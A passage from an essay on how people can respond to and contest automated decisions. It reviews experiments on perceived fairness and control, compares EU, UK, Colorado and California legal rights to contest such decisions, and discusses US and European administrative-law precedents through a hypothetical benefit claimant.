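Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the benefit of a hearing before a human and the benefit of one before an algorithm, but the estimated benefit was larger for a human in both studies. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Pooling the two studies gives a difference of about 0.17 points, which is on the edge of conventional significance. People evidently see some value in speaking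 to a machine, but they may well value it less than speaking to a person.

The second study also looked at why people preferred the human judge. The analysis attributed 29.3% of the gap in fairness ratings to beliefs about accuracy, 27.3% to beliefs about how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts, 12.0% to whether the judge understood John's perspective, and only 2.0% to whether John felt he could voice his arguments. All the doubts about mediation apply here too. But if the figures are roughly right, people distrust AI judges largely because they expect them to make mistakes, and a good evidence channel that visibly corrected mistakes might build more trust than a sympathetic interface would.

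About a fifth of the participants in these experiments could not correctly recall whether John had been given a hearing, which probably makes the hearing's effect look smaller than it was. The data also come from September 2020 and March 2021, before ChatGPT. Many participants had probably never had a sensible conversation with a computer, and people who now have them every day might take a hearing before an algorithm either more seriously or less seriously. Chen and colleagues asked about voice but not about influence over the outcome, so we can't tell from their results whether a hearing made John seem more in control.

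### Appeals that didn't help

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) got a more discouraging result when they tested appeals against content moderation, in which a social media platform removes posts or suspends accounts. Yurrita and colleagues report that none of the appeal designs made people think the decision was fairer. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that none of the designs improved feelings of control, or measures of accountability and trustworthiness, compared with having no appeal.

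One possible reason is that people used their appeals to dispute not only the particular decision but also the use of automation, the platform's inconsistency and its moderating content at all. An appeal can at best restore one post, so it gives them no influence over those wider problems. Jones only wants the wrong wages taken off her file, so an evidence channel suits her much better than it suits someone who thinks the whole system is illegitimate.

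Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, and the result may be specific to social media, where many users already had a low opinion of the companies. The result is still important because this is one of the few experiments in which researchers asked people about control after an automated decision.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what they measured, whose decision it was and when the person could speak.

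| Experiment | Whose decision | When they could speak | Fairness or satisfaction | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier | The participant's, in imagination | As part of the decision | Higher | Higher |
| Hellwig and colleagues | The participant's, in a real task | Before the decision | Higher | No result reported |
| Yurrita and colleagues | A fictional applicant's | After a refusal | Higher | Slightly higher, but still negative |
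| Chen and colleagues | A fictional litigant's | Before the decision | Higher | Not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | A social media user's | After the decision | No higher | No higher |

Separating fairness from control resolves some of the disagreement. Four of the five experiments found that giving people a say or an appeal improved their opinion of the procedure. Only three have results on control, and these range from a clear increase to no increase. An agency that cites this research to show that its appeal form gives claimants a sense of control is relying mostly on evidence about fairness.

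It probably also matters whether people are judging their own case. Somebody reading about Kim knows only what is on the page. Jones knows that she can prove what she earns, so she has good reason to expect her evidence to matter. Observers may therefore underestimate how much control a channel gives to a person with a strong case. But someone who has just lost money may be too angry to give the procedure any credit. Yurrita and colleagues wrote about a third person to reduce the influence of a bad outcome on the ratings. This made their comparison cleaner but left out the anger that real claimants would feel.

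Timing best explains the results in the table. Perceived control clearly increased when people could speak as part of the decision, but the increase was weak or absent when they could only respond to a refusal. This makes sense because before a decision, a person is giving information to someone who has not made up their mind, whereas afterwards they have to persuade someone to admit a mistake. If timing is what matters, a provisional decision should make people feel more in control than an appeal with the same form and the same reviewer.

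But timing can't fully explain the results, because speaking made the students in the 1990 experiment feel more in control even when it was too late to change the decision. The experiments in the table differ in so many ways that almost any explanation would fit five of them. To separate the explanations, someone would have to run one experiment in which some participants respond to a provisional decision and others appeal against a final one. Half of each group would deal with their own case and half would read about a stranger's, and everyone would answer the same questions about control.

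### What people do when they can appeal

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by watching how people behave. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Essex in which 1,022 participants ranked schools and an algorithm allocated the places. One of the algorithms, immediate acceptance, makes assignments final at each step. If a family ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in, its second choice may already be full, so a family can do better by pretending to prefer a less popular school.

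When participants had a right to appeal, the share who reported their true preferences under this algorithm rose by about 11 percentage points. The effect was 7 to 9 points smaller under deferred acceptance, an algorithm that keeps places provisional until the end and so gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. The evidence for this was stronger for one of the two appeal rules.

Participants seem to have taken the appeal seriously enough to risk an honest answer. This shows that a channel can influence people before they use it, and even if they never do, although it doesn't show how they felt. A similar study of benefits or loans would be worthwhile. Claimants who believe that an agency will look at their evidence should be more willing to spend time finding it, and that time may be a better sign of perceived control than a rating on a seven-point scale.

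In related research, people choose between keeping control and getting a better result. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in finance and dating. The control in these experiments is decision control, and people who keep it may well get a worse result if the algorithm chooses better than they do. An evidence channel need not involve this trade-off, because Jones can send in her payslips and still leave the decision to the agency.

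None of these experiments gave people an error in their own records and the means to prove it. Kim's application contained no known mistake, and the people watching temperature scales were only saying what they would like. John's camera case comes closest, because the dispute was about whether the lens was smudged. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.46 points in that case, compared with 0.21 for bail and 0.29 for sentencing, although the differences between the cases were not statistically significant. A more useful experiment would put a wrong income in each participant's file, give them a payslip showing the correct one and let them submit it. The software would correct the figure for some participants and ignore the payslip for others, while thanking everyone in the same words. If both groups reported the same amount of control, before and after seeing the result, we would know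 that such ratings are a poor measure of whether a channel works.

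## What do data-protection and AI laws entitle people to?

Some organisations let people respond to automated decisions voluntarily, while others do so because the law requires it. The EU has required it for certain decisions since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and Colorado and California will require it from January 2027. These laws apply to many kinds of decision, and most bind companies as well as public bodies. They exist alongside older constitutional and administrative rights to a hearing, which mainly bind governments.

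What such a law is worth to someone like Susan Jones depends on whether it covers her decision, whether she can object, add evidence or both, whether she can do so in time, and whether anybody has to answer. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can do | When | Who must answer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, if they rest on a contract or consent | Object and give their view | After the decision | The decider, normally within a month | May 2018 |
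| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Object and make representations | After the decision | The decider, with no deadline in these articles | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI | Get an explanation | After the decision | The decider | Probably December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions that a work platform's software takes or supports | Discuss the facts and ask for a review | After the decision | The platform, within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
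| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Decisions that software materially influences in seven fields | Correct data and ask for human review | After the decision | The decider, within 45 days for corrections under draft rules | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Decisions in which software replaces human judgment in five fields | Opt out or appeal | Before or after, at the business's choice | The business | 1 January 2027 |

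None of these laws requires a provisional decision that people can respond to before it becomes final. California's opt-out comes early, but it only lets people refuse automation. The laws therefore entitle people to respond only after a decision, when the experiments found that responding had the weakest effect on perceived control and when a claimant may already have lost her payments.

### The right to contest in the GDPR

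Article 22(1) bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision".

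The article doesn't mention evidence, but it is hard to contest an incorrect income figure without it, so a bank that refused to look at an applicant's payslips would probably be in breach.

The bigger problem for benefit claimants is that Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law, which probably include most automated benefit decisions. The authorising law must contain its own "suitable measures" to protect people, and these vary by country. If Jones lived in the EU, she might have to look to national law for her right to contest a decision.

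Two other articles would give her a more direct route. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 18 lets her restrict the use of a disputed figure while the agency checks it. She could use both before any decision if she knew that the other woman's wages were on her file. The agency might argue, though, that an important public interest lets it keep using the figure. It would normally have to tell her what it had done within a month, or within three months if the request was complex. If it refused, it would have to give reasons, and she could complain to a regulator or go to court. The GDPR's "right to object", in Article 21, concerns the use of personal data and is not an objection channel in the sense used here.

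#### Two rulings on credit scores

Many automated decisions involve two organisations, and it was long unclear which of them had to hear the affected person's objections. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the score and for the deletion of data the applicant thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret and argued that the banks made the decisions.

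The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a bank "draws strongly" on. Otherwise the bureau wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The Court also read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The ruling puts a duty on the organisation where the mistake is most likely to be. If a contractor ran Jones's data match and the agency nearly always followed it, the contractor's match might count as a decision too. It remains unclear how strongly an organisation must rely on a score or match for it to count as a decision, and a bank whose staff often depart from the score could argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

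In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, because they need it to use their rights under Article 22(3). Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

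The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. That would not always reveal an error, as Huang and Grote's mortgage example showed, but the GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data.

#### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal did not change the right to contest, which is in the third paragraph, so its main effect would have been to let companies automate more decisions, which people could still have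 contested.

The change may never happen. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer included it. The member states agreed on their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes that position as the starting point for negotiations with the European Parliament. The 2018 wording applies until those negotiations end.

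### Britain's right to make representations

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and enable them to make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

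Making representations means putting a case, which naturally includes facts and documents. This suits Jones better than expressing a point of view, because she has proof of her income rather than a view about it. The new articles also cover decisions that a law authorises, so they close the gap she would face in the EU.

The new articles, however, are vaguer than what they replaced. Under the old British rule for legally authorised decisions, the agency had to notify her in writing, and she had a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that wasn't solely automated. The new articles set no timetable and don't expressly require anyone to take her representations into account. Since June 2026, a separate provision has required organisations to acknowledge data-protection complaints within 30 days and to report the outcome without undue delay. This gets her an answer, but it is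 an indirect way to get a benefit restored.

All of this applies only if the decision was solely automated, which under the new articles means that no human was meaningfully involved. If HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved in suspending Child Benefit, these articles would not have helped the families who lost it by mistake.

### AI systems and platform work in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids that limit. It covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, including decisions about public benefits, credit and jobs. Someone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But the article gives them no right to object or add evidence. It also wouldn't apply to Jones's agency, whose program adds two figures and compares the total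 with a limit, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

The Act was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU amended it before then. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June. The amendment postponed the duties for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027. These include the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert also records new fixed dates for that duty. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on paper it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on the article without them.

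Couriers and drivers who work through apps are entitled to much more under the Platform Work Directive. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The platform must also name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

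The contact person comes closest to the dialogue that some participants in the loan experiment asked for. If a courier can explain that the customer gave the wrong address and immediately hear what the platform's records show, they will probably settle the matter faster than by exchanging forms.

However, a directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

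### Colorado's correction and review

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 but never applied it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 and that the legislature replaced it the next month. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned at the time that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the replacement. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the replacement's start date as 1 January 2027.

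The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions that software "materially influences", even if a person makes the final choice. The decisions must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services, including public benefits. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe it in plain language and explain the person's rights. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request "meaningful human review", which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

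These two rights match the two sorts of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish. Jones could use the right to correction to have the other woman's wages removed from her file. If the money were her own back pay, there would be nothing to correct, and she would need human review, which Colorado lets an organisation refuse on grounds of cost. The right to correction also doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so Jones couldn't use it to change a rating that marked her as a likely fraudster.

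The law might not apply to her case. It excludes technology used for fraud prevention, and an agency could describe income matching that way. It also binds only "a person doing business in Colorado", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers state agencies, even though it lists public benefits.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the start date. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make the right to correction much more useful:

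- The organisation must name each source of its data, including sources further up the chain.
- It may ask for documents only if it needs them to check accuracy, and must explain why.
- If it got the data from somebody else and has no documents to support it, the person's word that it is wrong is enough.
- It must report what it has done within 45 days.
- Where possible, it must suspend the adverse outcome until it has corrected the data.

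The last item matters most for anyone who already receives a payment. The notice can arrive 30 days after the decision and the answer 45 days after the request, so without a suspension Jones could spend 75 days without her benefit, plus the time she takes to write her request. The third item would probably not help her, because the agency does have a document, a genuine tax record, even though it concerns the wrong woman.

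### California's opt-out or appeal

California's regulations are narrower. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's list of covered decisions does not include public benefits or insurance.

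Where the rules do apply, the business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn it. If it offers the appeal, it must also let people send information for the reviewer to consider, so people can both object and add evidence. One exception covers software that only assesses a candidate's ability for a job or a university place, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no appeal under these rules, although California's privacy law separately gives people a right to correct their data.

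### Four kinds of right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify rights to contest a decision in two ways. A right can set out a detailed procedure (a "rule") or only a general standard, which leaves the procedure to the decision-maker. It can also be mainly procedural, which gives the person a hearing, or substantive, which entitles them to a particular result if the facts support their case. They illustrate the four combinations with existing laws.

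| | Mainly procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rule** | US takedown system for online copyright | US law on credit card billing errors |
| **General standard** | GDPR, Article 22(3) | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under the copyright system, a platform removes material when a rights holder complains. The user can send a counter-notice, and the platform must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the rights holder sues. The rules set out these steps precisely but don't require the platform to decide who is right.

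The billing law also sets out precise steps and defines what counts as an error. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The bank must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. Until then, it can't collect the disputed amount. If it finds an error, it must remove the charge.

The right to be forgotten entitles people to have search engines remove certain results about them, such as outdated ones, but the search company largely designs the process and weighs the public interest itself. Article 22(3) is the least specific of the four, since it doesn't set out how a bank should hear an applicant or when the applicant should win.

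The lack of a substantive right affects some people much more than others. Benefits law already entitles Jones to her payment if she earns less than £1,500, so a fair hearing is nearly all she needs. A loan applicant can prove that the bank had the wrong income figure and still be refused, because the bank doesn't owe anyone a loan. A purely procedural right may give the applicant little more than a chance to be heard.

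### How detailed should the procedure be?

Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. The main dispute in Colorado is whether the law should also spell out the procedure. The Colorado Department of Law wants its rules to clarify when a review is "meaningful" and when it is commercially reasonable. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the proposed reviewer would, where feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the software's help.

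Businesses object mainly to the burden of providing reviews. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, says its members might have only two months to find and train reviewers, give them access to evidence and set up record-keeping. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argues that if routine matters carry the same right to review as firings, companies will have less time for people who have suffered real harm.

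Both points are reasonable, but neither really justifies leaving the procedure to the company. AFSA's complaint supports a later start date, and CCIA's supports covering only serious decisions, which the Colorado law partly does by excluding low-stakes and routine ones.

The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act requires a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider relevant, available primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand that output. Without these further conditions, a trained official could confirm the stop to Jones's payments just by checking the software's arithmetic. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues more broadly on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the revised October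 draft of the rules goes beyond the law, which Crenshaw reads as requiring only training and the power to override.

Crenshaw also wants companies to disclose only categories of sources, arguing that tracing every supplier is burdensome and could expose trade secrets. This would undo much of the right to correction. Jones couldn't spot the mistake from the words "tax records", but she would notice it at once if she saw the name of an employer she has never worked for, in a town she has never lived in. A third request would exclude software that only applies fixed criteria, such as an income cut-off. The Department's first draft treats a housing grant with a $75,000 income limit as covered. People in Jones's position need such software to stay covered, because a simple rule applied to the wrong data can do as much damage as a sophisticated model.

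Some evidence suggests that the success of a challenge depends on access to information. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that challengers without access to the evidence almost never succeeded. This doesn't prove that access wins cases, because people with weak cases may also be less likely to obtain it, but it's difficult for people to rebut a figure they haven't seen. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the Colorado rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with those grounds.

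The best argument for flexibility is that a hospital, a landlord and a benefits agency need different forms, staff and kinds of proof, and a legislature will not get all of them right. Detailed rules can also encourage an organisation to complete the steps without thinking about the case. These are good reasons to let decision-makers choose between a phone call and a web form, or between a hearing and a written review.

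The law has good reason not to let the decider choose whether to disclose the data, whether to answer the evidence, how long to take, and who goes without the money in the meantime. The decider gains from a worse procedure, because every claimant who gives up saves it work and often money. The billing law handles this well. A bank can't collect a disputed charge, so it has a strong incentive to investigate quickly. A law that kept Jones's payments going until the agency had answered her evidence would give the agency the same incentive.

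Specific rules are also easier to enforce, which matters in Colorado because only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Jones could not sue under the law, and an organisation that broke it would usually get 60 days to fix the violation before facing any action. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Someone working two days a week can check whether a company answered its letters within 45 days, but could not judge whether thousands of reviews were meaningful.

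## How do the channels fit into administrative procedure?

Public bodies had to hear the people they made decisions about long before data-protection law gave anyone a right to contest an automated decision. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies decide about individuals, follows much the same order in most countries. The agency tells the person what it intends to do and why, and she gets a chance to respond. It then decides and gives reasons. If she still disagrees, the agency reviews its own decision, and after that she can go to a tribunal or court. Susan Jones could therefore send in her payslips before or after the agency decides. Agencies that automate tend to drop the chance to respond before the decision and keep only the one after it.

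### What each step is for

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) uses Australian administrative law as a model for challenging algorithmic decisions. It lists the features of that law that help or limit people contesting a decision, and turns each one into questions for designers. The list is informal and draws mainly on Lyons's legal training and work in government, so it is a starting point rather than a survey of the law.

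In Australia it is good practice to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them answer. After the decision, a person can request a statement of reasons, which gives the findings on the important facts, the evidence behind those findings, and the reasons for the decision. Jones needs the part about evidence because it would include the other woman's tax record.

Reviews also differ in what they can change. In a merits review, the reviewer considers whether the agency reached the right decision and can replace it with a new one. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully, and usually orders it to decide again if it did not. Jones would much prefer a merits review, because a judge who found that the agency had ignored her letter would probably send her back to the same agency. Australians usually start with an internal merits review,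 and Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that conducted one would repeat its first answer, as it would if it used the same £3,300.

They also warn against expecting too much from individual challenges. An appeal can correct one person's case without revealing that a program makes the same mistake about thousands of others. Finding such repeated errors is a job for an audit or an ombudsman.

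The early steps are of little use to people who can't see what they are answering. Lyons and colleagues describe how twelve Houston teachers and their union sued over a statistical system that the school district used to evaluate teachers and sometimes to end their contracts. The company that built the system kept its methods secret. The teachers successfully argued that they had no meaningful way to challenge the results, and that this violated their constitutional right to due process.

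### Why automation moves the hearing

Software can match ten thousand claims to tax records overnight, but staff have to read the claimants' replies. If the agency must consider every reply before it stops any payments, it can act only as fast as its staff can read. If it stops the payments first, it has to deal only with people who complain. Part of the money an agency saves by automating this way therefore comes from not holding hearings for people who don't ask for one after their payments stop.

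Since 1976, Germany's general Administrative Procedures Act has normally required a hearing before an adverse decision, but it makes an exception for decisions issued with the help of automatic equipment. A similar exception applies to the duty to give reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue in *Germany* (2026) that the hearing exception needs revising, because agencies now issue fully digital decisions and have better technology for hearing people. This seems right. In 1976 a computer could print letters in bulk but could not process the replies. An agency can now send Jones a link to the record it matched to her claim and ask whether it is hers.

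Dutch law has a different justification for skipping the hearing. Under the General Administrative Law Act, an agency can usually make a decision about money without a hearing if the person can object later and an objection can completely undo the harm. The rule doesn't mention computers, but it suits automated decisions because most mass decisions are about money. Whether it protects Jones depends on what counts as completely undoing the harm. If a refund is enough, the agency hardly ever has to hear from her before it decides.

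*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites work by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on how automated tools in American agencies can weaken several safeguards at once. People get eligibility decisions and other outputs without explanations they can understand, and the record may contain too little for a court to review. These losses reinforce each other. If nobody asked Jones about the wages and nobody recorded why the program attributed them to her, a later reviewer has little evidence besides the figure she is disputing.

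### A hearing before the money stops

The best-known legal argument for an early hearing comes from a welfare case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided before benefits decisions were automated. Twenty New York City residents complained that officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a proper hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued, without settling whether he used drugs.

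By the time the case reached the Court, the city already gave recipients several chances to respond. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that the payments should stop before the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped, but the recipient could still have a full hearing before an independent officer and, if successful, receive the missed payments.

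The Court held that this was not enough. A person on welfare has nothing else to live on, so wrongly stopping payments leaves an eligible person without money for food or rent during the dispute. It also makes the dispute harder to win, because someone looking for their next meal has less time and energy for dealing with officials. Back pay can't make up for either harm. The Constitution therefore required a hearing before the payments stopped, at which recipients could speak to the person deciding, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they had one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons.

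The judges were particularly sceptical of written evidence. Many recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't afford help. In writing, they also couldn't respond to what seemed to worry the official, as they could in person. An agency that offers claimants only an upload page should take these problems seriously, although Jones's payslips need less explaining than most people's evidence.

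The early hearing required by the ruling need not resemble a trial or produce a full record, because its only purpose is to prevent payments from being stopped by mistake. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court added that a state can skip the early hearing if it keeps paying until the full one, because the Constitution requires only one hearing, held before payments stop.

Justice Hugo Black dissented. He argued that some of the nine million Americans then on welfare were not entitled to it, and that the ruling forced governments to keep paying these people money they would probably never get back. He also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants more thoroughly, so people in need would wait longer for their first payment. The majority accepted that much of the money would be lost but thought quick hearings could limit the cost. Black's second point is harder to answer, because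 a rule that protects people who already receive a benefit can harm people still waiting for one, who have no payments for a court to protect.

### Three factors

Six years later the Court declined to extend this protection to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 the agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote to him that it had provisionally found his disability over. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more information. Eldridge replied that his back problem was arthritis, not a strain, and that the agency already had enough evidence. In July the Social Security Administration told him that his payments would end after that month. He sued for a hearing like the one in Goldberg.

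Writing for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors that American courts still use to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of that safeguard

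Powell thought that Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits don't depend on financial need. A disabled worker might have savings, a working spouse or other benefits. The existing procedure also seemed reliable to him, because most cases depended on written medical reports, and doctors can write clearly. Recipients got a summary of the evidence and could answer it in writing, and their representatives could read the whole file. As for the government's interest, Powell expected most people to ask for a hearing if their payments continued until then. Payments to those who lost might come out of the same limited budget that supports people who deserve help.

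In Mathews, Eldridge had notice, reasons and a chance to send evidence before his payments stopped. The Court refused him only an in-person hearing before that point, so the common view that the case allowed agencies to act first and hear people later is only partly accurate. An agency that stops payments because of an automated match and invites objections afterwards gives people less than Eldridge got.

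The weakest part of the opinion is its estimate of the harm. Powell conceded that people waited more than a year after losing their benefits for a decision based on a hearing, and that their families typically had modest means. The median family of a disabled worker had liquid assets of $940. Justice William Brennan, who had written the Goldberg opinion, pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. Eldridge was not on welfare when his payments stopped, but losing them soon put him in much the same position as people who were.

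### The test applied to Jones

No American court would hear Jones's case, but the three factors are a sensible way to think about it. Her benefit depends on her low income, so her interest is close to that of the people in Goldberg. Powell relied partly on the fact that the poorest disabled workers also received a means-tested benefit that did come with an early hearing. Jones's benefit is itself means-tested, and she may have no other to fall back on if she loses it.

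The risk of error is more complicated. Powell wrote that procedures should suit most cases, not the rare exceptions, but an average can hide mistakes that fall repeatedly on people with common names. A matching program that is right 98% of the time may still be wrong about a large share of the people called Susan Jones. The agency knows which matches rest on a name alone and which also share a date of birth and a national insurance number, so it can estimate the risk for each group and write to people before acting when the match is weak.

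An additional safeguard would help her a great deal, since one letter from her employer would settle the matter. An in-person hearing would add little, because income can mostly be established from documents, as medical condition could in Mathews. But if the disputed wages were her own back pay, she would have to explain why they shouldn't count, and a conversation would be more useful. Even in 1976, Social Security offices interviewed some people whose benefits were in doubt because they seemed to have gone back to work, including the self-employed and farm workers.

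The cost to the agency depends mainly on how often the program is wrong. Suppose it flags 1,000 people who each receive £400 a month. Writing to them before stopping payments delays every stop by a month and costs £15 per person in postage and staff time. The agency eventually recovers half of what it overpays, and 80% of the eligible people prove their case in time. These numbers are invented. The only real figure is 59%, the share of claimants in HMRC's Child Benefit exercise who turned out to be eligible or still working in Britain.

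| Share of flagged people who are eligible | People spared a wrongful stop | Cost to the agency | Cost per person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | £195,000 | £2,438 |
| 30% | 240 | £155,000 | £646 |
| 59% | 472 | £97,000 | £206 |

Writing first is an easy choice at 59% and debatable at 10%, though even then £2,438 may still be less than the cost of one eviction. The agency can improve all three figures by allowing two weeks instead of a month, but fewer people may reply in time. The calculation leaves out the agency's savings from conducting fewer reviews.

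The second column depends on people reading the letter, understanding it and finding the right document, and the 80% may well be too optimistic. Courts don't do this calculation, and hardship can't be measured precisely in pounds. But the calculation shows that an agency needs to know how often its program is wrong before it can sensibly choose between writing first and stopping first. If it has never checked, it has no good basis for claiming that early notice is too expensive.

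On these factors, Jones should get notice, the disputed record and time to reply before the agency stops her payments. She probably doesn't need a hearing in person, although a phone number would help people who have trouble writing. An American court might require more, because Goldberg still covers benefits based on need. The constitutional right to due process applies only to government, so it wouldn't require any of this from a private bank or employer.

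### Germany's free-text field

German tax offices can assess a return entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in a text box on the return, according to a translation of the Fiscal Code in LawEuro's *I. General provisions. 1st Subchapter. Tax assessment. Assessment and determination procedures*. The box is for facts that go beyond the other entries or differ from them, and the main form for income tax and VAT has included it since the 2017 tax year (Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, 2025, *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld*).

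The text box is an unusually good channel for additional evidence because taxpayers can use it before the decision, on a form they are already completing. They don't have to allege a mistake, meet a standard of proof or know how the software works. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe two other ways a return can reach an official, which, unlike the text box, the taxpayer does not control. A risk-management system flags unusual returns using criteria that the tax authorities keep confidential, and staff check some returns at random.

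It also puts some responsibility on the taxpayer. Zumwinkel and colleagues, who advise businesses, write that someone who can see that automatic processing would produce a wrong assessment must provide the missing information, in the box or in a separate letter. Otherwise the return may be incomplete, with possible tax or even criminal consequences. They recommend using the box only if the assessment would otherwise probably be wrong. If everyone used it as a precaution, officials would again have to read every return.

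The box would not help Jones, because she isn't filling in a form when the agency's program adds the other woman's wages to her file. Applicants can use a channel at the application stage to report what they know is unusual, but not to catch an error that the agency introduces later from somebody else's data.

Outside tax, German agencies that use automatic equipment have had a general duty since 2017 to consider facts a party provides if they matter to the individual case and the automatic process would not have picked them up. A similar rule covers social benefits. Such facts are close to what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. If Jones reported that the money was back pay, a German agency couldn't answer that its software has no field for that. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports a similar proposal from an American workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers,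 who wanted people to be able to present any factor relevant to the legal standard, even if the automated process left it out.

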